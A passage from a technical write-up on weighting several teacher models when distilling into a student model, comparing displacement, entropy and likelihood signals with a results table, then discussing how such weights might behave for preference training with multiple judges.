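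In one example from the paper, the student had to complete "1558 - 594 =". The mathematics teacher's most likely token was 964, which is correct, but both other teachers favoured 962. A majority vote would have taught the student the wrong number. TrustMOPD gave the mathematics teacher a weight of 0.999.

To compare displacement with other signals, the researchers calibrated each signal separately and used the same seventh power. Teacher likelihood here is the probability a teacher gives to the token the student wrote. The table shows the average score on mathematics, code and instruction tests over five training runs. The student started at 24.89. Most of the mixed prompts combine two skills.

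| Signal for the weights | Single-skill prompts | Mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 27.95 | 27.65 |
| Teacher likelihood | 28.41 | 28.33 |
| Negative entropy | 28.41 | 28.93 |
| Divergence between teacher and student | 27.96 | 27.35 |
| Displacement without calibration | 29.73 | 29.13 |
| Displacement with calibration | 30.04 | 30.41 |

On single-skill prompts, weighting teachers by displacement gained 2.09 points over equal weights. Weighting by likelihood and by negative entropy each gained only 0.46, which could be chance variation between runs. On mixed prompts, displacement gained 2.76 points and likelihood 0.68. Confidence weights based on entropy gained 1.28, so they did help there, but only about half as much as displacement. The comparison may be slightly unfair to entropy, because the seventh power was the best of four settings for displacement on mixed prompts,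 and another power might suit entropy better.

Calibration mattered less than one would expect from the raw displacements, especially on single-skill prompts. This is partly because the code teacher is also fairly good at mathematics, so giving it too much weight did limited harm. It scored 20.6 on the mathematics tests, compared with 22.5 for the mathematics teacher and 17.0 for the untrained student.

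The advantage over equal weights also held for a 7-billion-parameter student with different teachers, where it was 1.40 points on single-skill prompts and 1.15 on mixed ones. On single-skill prompts, the original student did almost as well as one whose teacher was chosen based on each prompt's known subject (30.04 compared with 30.18).

TrustMOPD averages the teachers' log-probabilities instead of their probabilities. With two answers, this is the same as averaging the teachers' gaps. In the three-teacher case, the gaps in favour of the wrong answer are 2.94, −1.39 and −1.39 nats. With equal weights, the average gap is 0.06 nats, which gives the wrong answer a target probability of 0.51, compared with 0.45 when the probabilities were averaged. Averaging log-probabilities can therefore let one overconfident teacher outweigh two others, even with equal weights.

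### Preferences and values

The closest published design to preference training is *Judging the Judges* (2026). Several judges rate responses from 1 to 5, and the student's reward is a weighted average of their ratings. Each judge's token probabilities give an average rating and a variance, and its weight is the inverse of the variance. This worked best of the confidence weights the paper compares, but it can give overconfident judges much more weight. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.9 to a rating of 5 and 0.1 to a rating of 4, the variance is 0.09. If those probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the variance is 0.0099, so without a cap the judge gets about nine times the weight for almost the same average rating.

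Confidence weights have a further problem on disputed items, where the most accurate teacher should be unsure. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, one teacher gives A a probability of 0.60, and another gives it 0.95. Equal weights set the target at about 0.78, which is too high. Inverse-entropy weighting gives the overconfident teacher 77% of the weight and raises the target to 0.87. Checking the weights against true labels doesn't solve this, because there may be no true label. If the rule from Zhang and colleagues used one randomly chosen person's vote as the label, the average target would still be 0.74.

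Displacement might not work well for preferences either. In the TrustMOPD experiments, the teachers learned from rewards that a program could check, so large changes from the reference were often improvements. A teacher trained on a reward model's scores might have changed just as much by learning to favour confident wording. The weights also depend on where the teachers started, not on which answer is better. Suppose the reference gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.25 in the three-teacher case. The confident teacher has moved by 4.0 nats and the others by 0.3, so with equal calibration constants the confident teacher gets almost all the weight. If the reference gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.90 instead, the confident teacher has moved by only 0.7 nats and the others by 3.6, so its weight is close to zero.

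Sun and colleagues say that their calibration doesn't estimate the probability of being correct, and that personalised decisions would need their own tests. Their method also requires teachers that share a starting model, so it can't use a panel of models from different companies.

A direct test would need pairs of answers with many human votes on each pair. Researchers could train students from the same teachers with equal, entropy-based and displacement-based weights, then compare each student's preference probabilities with the vote shares on new pairs. Without such a test, the safer choice for preferences is to calibrate each teacher's gap to human votes, then weight the teachers equally.
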